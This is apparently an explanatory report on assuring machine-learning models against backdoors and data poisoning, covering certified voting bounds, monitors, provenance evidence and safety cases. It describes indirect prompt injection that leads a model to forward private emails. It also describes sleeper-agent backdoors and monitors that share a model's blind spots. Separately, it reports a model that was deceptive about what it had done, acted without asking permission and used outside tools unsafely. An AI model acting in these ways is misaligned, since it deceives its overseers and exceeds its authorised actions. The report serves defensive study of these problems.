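The assistant picks the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so many of its stable answers must be wrong. Running all the models in turn on a single graphics processor takes 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the delay back down, but the extra hardware would cost money. Fine-tuning only the last three layers makes the system about six times faster, with a median bound of 163 examples and an accuracy of 54%.

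The bounds are much smaller for free text. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences, used to make assistants helpful and harmless, into 20 parts. With one poisoned example, simple voting certified that about the first six tokens of an answer would not change. With nine poisoned examples, the average fell to half a token or less. The guarantee against a specific harmful answer covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example, and eight or nine tokens, roughly half a sentence, when there were nine.

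When they certify 100 prompts together, they report at least 21 tokens even with nine poisoned examples, because the attacker has to spread those nine examples over all the prompts. This is useful when harm requires many bad answers, but less useful when a single one, such as a wrong bank transfer, is enough.

In practice, the same vote worked against far more poisoned data than the nine examples its proof covers. When an existing attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, its success rate for one target fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the 20 models together. Unlike the proof, this result covers only attacks that somebody has run.

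### Which buyer gets a guarantee?

Who trains the model largely decides which of these certificates is available.

| Certificate | Who trains | What limits the attacker | Which triggers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | The defender | The number of examples inserted or deleted | Any that would not fool clean models |
| Weber and colleagues | The defender | The combined length of all changes to training images | Small changes, with labels left alone |
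| Rose and Oprea | The defender | The number of altered examples and the length of each change | Small changes to the input |
| Xiang and colleagues | Anyone, including the attacker | One trigger and one target class | Small changes that survive noise |
| Ghitu and Wicker | The defender, from a trusted base model | The number of fine-tuning examples changed | Left open |

Xiang and colleagues hope that the two approaches will one day cover every attack, because a backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable during training. But the same person would have to be able to use both, and a buyer of a finished model can't add noise to its training data. A trigger can also be easy to learn and still be too large for most of the detector's guarantees, as the yellow square is.

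Reese and colleagues seem too optimistic about certified repair. They see it as a way to end the cycle in which attackers break each new defence, and they describe it as working across domains and a wide range of threat models, with randomised smoothing during training as an example. But each certificate in the table depends on a specific threat model, and smoothing the training data doesn't help the buyer in TrojAI's own threat model. The closest thing to a proved repair for that buyer is the 2024 work of Goldwasser and colleagues on data with a simple structure.

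For now, certificates make most sense for a company that fine-tunes a model it already trusts on data from strangers. If the company can limit each stranger to 100 of 50,000 examples, a bound of 249 covers two strangers working together, and that protection may justify training 500 small models. But on a task like CIFAR-10, the company would lose more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against nine images.

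## What a claim of trustworthiness has to establish

Levine and Feizi's voting classifier for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 30% of ordinary pictures, and it would still do so if its certificate covered 9,000 poisoned images instead of nine. Someone who relies on a model needs it to be right, and usually needs other things that backdoor research doesn't measure. The table splits the claim "this model can be trusted" into properties that people can check separately.

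| Property | Evidence that would support it | Defence result that does not establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody covered by a stated threat model has planted behaviour in it | Records of who could change the data, the training run and the weights; a scan with a known miss rate for that kind of attack | A low ASR after the repair of one known backdoor |
| It behaves acceptably on rare and hostile inputs, whatever the cause | Skilled testers' attempts to make it fail; certificates for small changes to the input; monitoring during use | A clean scan, or a finding that a working trigger is natural |
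| It handles ordinary inputs correctly | Tests on fresh examples from the place where people will use it | A small loss of clean accuracy after a repair |
| All of this stays true after fine-tuning, compression and connection to tools | The same tests, repeated on the finished system | A scan of the model as downloaded |
| Its origin is known | Signatures, repeatable training, proofs of training | Any test of the model's behaviour |
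| It has the other qualities that its use demands, such as fairness and privacy | Error rates for each group of people; attempts to extract personal data | A clean scan, a low ASR or a poisoning certificate |

No detector can find every backdoor, so nobody can support the bare claim that a model has none. The first property therefore includes a threat model, because a claim about one kind of attacker is easier to support. A company that worries about strangers editing web pages can filter its data, limit how many documents come from any one source, and use a scanner that it has tested on models poisoned with a few hundred documents. These measures do little against a contractor who trained the model. To address that threat, the company would need to control the training run or have good evidence of what the contractor did.

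### Failures that need no backdoor

Hostile inputs can make a model misbehave even if nobody has tampered with it. Natural trojans are one example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes another, called indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in a web page or an email that a language model will later read. The model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so it may obey the attacker's text and, for example, forward private emails. A backdoor scan won't reveal this risk, because the weights contain no planted behaviour.

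Random testing is a slow way to rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *q*. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. That result applies only to inputs drawn at random, and an attacker will look for inputs that make the model fail.

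Averages can also hide failures on ordinary inputs. Suppose a face-recognition model is right 96% of the time for everybody, and a repair lowers its accuracy to 76% for a tenth of its users. Its overall accuracy is now

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76% = 94%.

After the repair, the model makes six times as many mistakes for one user in ten. A study that reports a single figure for clean accuracy would show a loss of only two percentage points. To notice the effect on this group, the owner has to measure accuracy for each group separately, as one would when checking a model for fairness.

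Privacy requires separate tests, since a model may leak an email address simply because the address was in its training text. Vassilev and colleagues cite results in which certain language models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, and they note that access to fine-tuning can increase the risk.

Most owners also change a model before they use it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and some image models pass scans when downloaded but misbehave after customisation. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, so the compressed model's weights differ from the ones that were scanned. This rounding can change the model's answer when two options had almost equal scores. Connecting a model to tools doesn't change the weights but makes mistakes more serious, because the model can then act on them, for example by emailing a bad sentence to customers.

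OpenAI found that even letting a model work for longer can make earlier tests inadequate. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use by employees, in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to do something unwanted, so good results on shorter tasks were weak evidence about long ones.

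### What NIST and EU law require

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and resistance to attack is only one of them. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, which roughly means that it does its job and keeps doing it. It is also safe, secure and resilient against attack, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

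Backdoor defences relate most directly to security and resilience. A backdoor can also make a system unsafe or unfair, for instance by causing it to reject loan applications from a particular district. But a system may learn to do the same from past lending decisions, without any backdoor.

NIST adds that developers have to balance the characteristics to suit each system. For example, the voting behind certificates protects a model against poisoning but can also make it slower or less accurate. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the user would lose from an attack and from a wrong or late answer.

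The 2025 taxonomy is narrower. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks and explicitly leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. They also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application. An organisation could therefore follow all their advice on attacks and still have a model that is too inaccurate to use.

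They acknowledge that an evaluation against prompt attacks measures a model's vulnerability at a particular moment. The result can become outdated when someone invents a new attack, trains the model further or makes it more capable. An evaluation can also underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do. The same warnings apply to a backdoor scan, whose result depends on the attacks its designers knew about.

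Vassilev and colleagues also warn that a system for detecting harmful inputs or outputs may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of hostile requests, and a monitor missed 10% of harmful answers in earlier tests. If the failures are independent, 0.4% of hostile requests produce a harmful answer that the monitor misses. If the monitor comes from the same base model and has the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as 4%. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. That is good advice, but it is hard to calculate how much protection the safeguards give together unless someone has tested them together.

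Some of these requirements are law in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a model like the hypothetical bank's in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper would normally count as high-risk. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and must perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

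These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 15 requires "appropriate" measures against poisoning, not proof that a model has no backdoor. This is sensible, since nobody could supply such proof for an ordinary neural network. But the article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum detection rate, so a company could decide that a scanner tested on one backdoor is enough, unless a regulator or a technical standard requires more. The article's general duty of resilience also concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and it is debatable whether that includes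 a contractor hired to train the model.

### Is freedom from backdoors enough, and is it needed?

A program can have no backdoor and still be untrustworthy. For example, a bank should not trust a program that approves loans at random, even though it has no backdoor.

More realistic failures can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own X-rays, with its own staff and computers, to recognise pneumonia. The sickest patients were too weak to leave their beds, so staff X-rayed them with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each picture. The model learns to associate the mark with pneumonia. It does well on the hospital's own test pictures but badly at a clinic that uses a different machine. Complete records of the data, training run and weights would show that nobody had planted anything, but the model would still misdiagnose patients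 at the clinic.

OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over problems that removing a backdoor would not have addressed. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. According to OpenAI, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The explanation doesn't mention an attacker or planted behaviour. The example is less clear-cut than the coin toss, because nobody has shown that the model has no backdoor.

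It is less clear whether a trustworthy model must be free of backdoors, because some planted behaviour is harmless or even useful. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which Carlini and others put "canaries", artificial strings that are easy to recognise, into a language model's training data and then tried to extract them to measure how much the model had memorised. If the model completes a canary when a prompt contains its beginning, that behaviour fits the usual definition of a backdoor, since someone with access to the data planted it and it appears only with a particular input. A model's owner can similarly plant a secret question and answer to prove later that a copy was stolen, and neither kind of planted behaviour is a good reason to distrust the model.

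One objection is that a buyer has to take the owner's word for it. A hostile contractor could describe a real backdoor as an ownership mark, and a harmless mark could hide a second behaviour planted at the same time. The owner can partly answer this by disclosing the mark to an auditor, who can check what it does. Another reason to doubt necessity is that people can use a model without trusting it if designers assume it will produce malicious output and limit the data it can reach and the actions it can take.

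To trust the model itself, a user needs it to be free only of planted behaviour that would be harmful in the intended use. Disclosure of any planted behaviour makes this easier to check.

### What a signature proves

Tests of behaviour cannot establish where a model came from. For that, buyers need evidence about the files or the training run. Digital signatures are the cheapest kind:

1. The developer runs the model's files through a hash function, which turns them into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string.
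2. The developer signs the string with a secret key.
3. The buyer calculates the hash of the downloaded files and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

If the check succeeds, the buyer has the same files that the keyholder signed. This protects against somebody who alters the model on a download site, for instance by editing a few neurons as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment. But the signature doesn't show what the model does, how the developer trained it, or whether the data was clean. The hostile contractor in *BadNets* could sign the classifier that misreads stop signs, and the signature would be valid. Provided nobody had stolen the key, it would show who released the model, which could help the customer decide who was responsible.

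Repeatable training provides evidence of how the weights came about. The developer shares the data, the code and all random settings, and an independent party repeats the training. If the weights match, that recipe produced them. The auditor can then look for problems in the recipe, though 250 poisoned documents among billions are easy to overlook, and a rerun will reproduce their backdoor. The auditor also has to check how the developer chose the random numbers, because a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in them.

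Identical weights are hard to reproduce because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting differences can grow during training. An auditor can require a fixed order, which may slow training, or accept weights that are close, which leaves an attacker some room to make small changes.

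Rerunning the whole process also takes as much computation as the original training, so an auditor may prefer spot checks. Suppose the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, dividing the training into 1,000 segments, and the auditor reruns 50 of them chosen at random. If the developer tampered with 60 segments, the auditor has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer tampered with only one, the chance is 5%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching an attacker who has to tamper with many segments than one who needs to change the weights only once.

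A cryptographic proof of training can remove the need to rerun the training. The developer publishes a hash of the data, then proves that a given algorithm, applied to data with that hash, produced the weights. Some kinds of proof keep the data secret, which suits a company with private records or trade secrets, but then the buyer can't inspect the data for poisoned examples. Such proofs also take a lot of computation to produce, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out.

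| Evidence | What it proves | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | These are the files that the keyholder signed | Changes after signing | Anything that happened before signing |
| Full repetition of training | The stated data, code and random settings produce these weights | Undisclosed changes to the weights | Poisoned data, dishonest code, rigged random numbers |
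| Cryptographic proof of training | A stated algorithm produced these weights from data with a stated hash | Undisclosed changes to the weights or the algorithm | Poisoned data and, unless the proof covers their choice, rigged random numbers |

A buyer who combines a signature with one of the other two kinds of evidence can trace a file back to particular data and a particular procedure, but still doesn't know whether the data was clean. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all the public datasets and pre-trained models that developers use. Records of where the data came from still help, because they show who could have poisoned it and how much each source contributed. A developer can use those figures to check whether a certificate covers the likely attackers.

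### Putting the evidence into an argument

Signatures, scans and accuracy tests are evidence for different claims, and someone has to explain how together they support a claim of trustworthiness. Engineers in other fields do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and states the assumptions and known objections. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so a case for using a model to sort photos can't simply be reused when the same model is put in a car. They describe the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as still young.

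*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines how a developer might argue that a system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would not misuse its abilities. A possible backdoor affects all three arguments. If a trigger unlocks a dangerous skill, an ordinary capability test may miss it. Safeguards have to work on triggered outputs as well as ordinary ones. The third argument is the most vulnerable, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can behave well throughout safety training and still misbehave when its trigger appears.

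Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, called for a clear, checkable argument that ideally puts a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

Doubts also add up in a long argument. Suppose a case depends on four claims: the records are complete, the scanner works on this kind of model, the repair worked, and the accuracy tests match real use. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts are related, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A case that gives a confidence for each claim but none for the conclusion can therefore look stronger than it is.

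In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by earning rewards) for its most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways with each new level of capability.

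*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) on a Chinese financial news site, describes what the documents would have to cover. Developers would review the training data and fix tasks that a model could cheat on to earn a reward. They would isolate the model from outside systems and monitor its actions in real time. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run would stop automatically.

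The proposal also includes procedures for challenging and withdrawing the argument. Someone from another team must write a dissent that covers any flaws they find in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The senior reviewers include the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the argument holds. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the argument, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

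The proposal deals mainly with misbehaviour that arises during training, but these procedures would suit claims about backdoors too. A dissenter could ask whether the scanner had ever caught a backdoor triggered by a topic, and a newly published attack that evades the scanner would be a reason to reopen the case. The review of training data might also expose some poisoned examples. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Following them would therefore not show that a model remains safe after a customer fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools.

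Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they rely on listing risks, presumably because a list contains only what its writers thought of. The same objection applies to a repair that researchers have tested against seven known attacks. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for backdoors, since the owner learns something important about the model even from a blocked attempt to send data to an outsider.

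Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced a safety case process. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls after release. The evidence in a safety case would therefore have to change at each stage. This is OpenAI's own account, which is weak evidence of how well the process works.

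### Rewriting a weak claim

Anyone who claims that a model is safe because a backdoor was removed needs to specify which backdoor it was, how they know it is gone, and what the model is safe for. The invented example below shows how they might do this.

A company sells a classifier that assigns photographs of parcels to one of nine hazard classes or to "ordinary". It discovers that a photo supplier slipped poisoned pictures into the training data, so that a green sticker makes the model label hazardous parcels "ordinary". The company removes the pictures and repairs the model by training it further on clean ones. It could then make the following claim.

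| Part | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | This claim covers version 3 of the model, identified by the hash of its files, for sorting parcels at two warehouses with the current cameras. |
| Threat model | The supplier could add and label photographs but could not change the code or the weights. A person sending parcels can attach stickers but cannot read the weights or test pictures on the model. |
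| Claim | The green sticker now gets a hazardous parcel labelled "ordinary" in fewer than 1 in 150 cases, and a scan found no sign of other sticker triggers. |
| Evidence on the known trigger | The sticker worked on 12 of 3,000 photographs of different hazardous parcels, compared with 97% before the repair. The most successful of 200 altered stickers worked on 3%. |
| Evidence on other triggers | The scanner did not flag the model. It flagged 36 of 40 similar models in which the company had planted other stickers, and 2 of 40 clean ones. |
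| Evidence on ordinary use | The model classified 97% of 5,000 recent photographs correctly, and at least 94% in every hazard class. |
| Error rates | At 95% confidence, the green sticker's success rate is below 0.65%. The scanner misses about 10% of planted stickers (95% interval: 3% to 24%). |
| Expiry | The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the cameras or the hazard labels, if researchers publish an attack that evades the scanner, or if a stickered parcel gets through. |
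| Known objections | The supplier may have planted a trigger that is not a sticker. Someone who obtained the weights could probably design a better sticker. The company carried out all the tests itself. |

If someone sends 50 hazardous parcels with the green sticker, and the success rate is at its upper limit of 0.65%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9935⁵⁰, or about 28%, assuming the attempts are independent. With the most successful altered sticker, the chance over 50 parcels is 78%. Given these figures, a warehouse manager might have staff open a random sample of the parcels labelled "ordinary", or all those with unfamiliar stickers.

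The clean scan also needs careful reading, because this model's history makes a second backdoor more likely than in a model picked at random. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier planted another sticker trigger. With a scanner that misses 10% of such triggers and flags 5% of clean models, the chance after a clean scan is

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

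If the scanner really misses 24%, which its test results do not rule out, the chance is about 6%. A warehouse where staff also check the shipping papers might accept either figure. An airline that loads the parcels onto passenger flights would probably want a model retrained from scratch without the supplier's pictures, and would still have people inspect the cargo.
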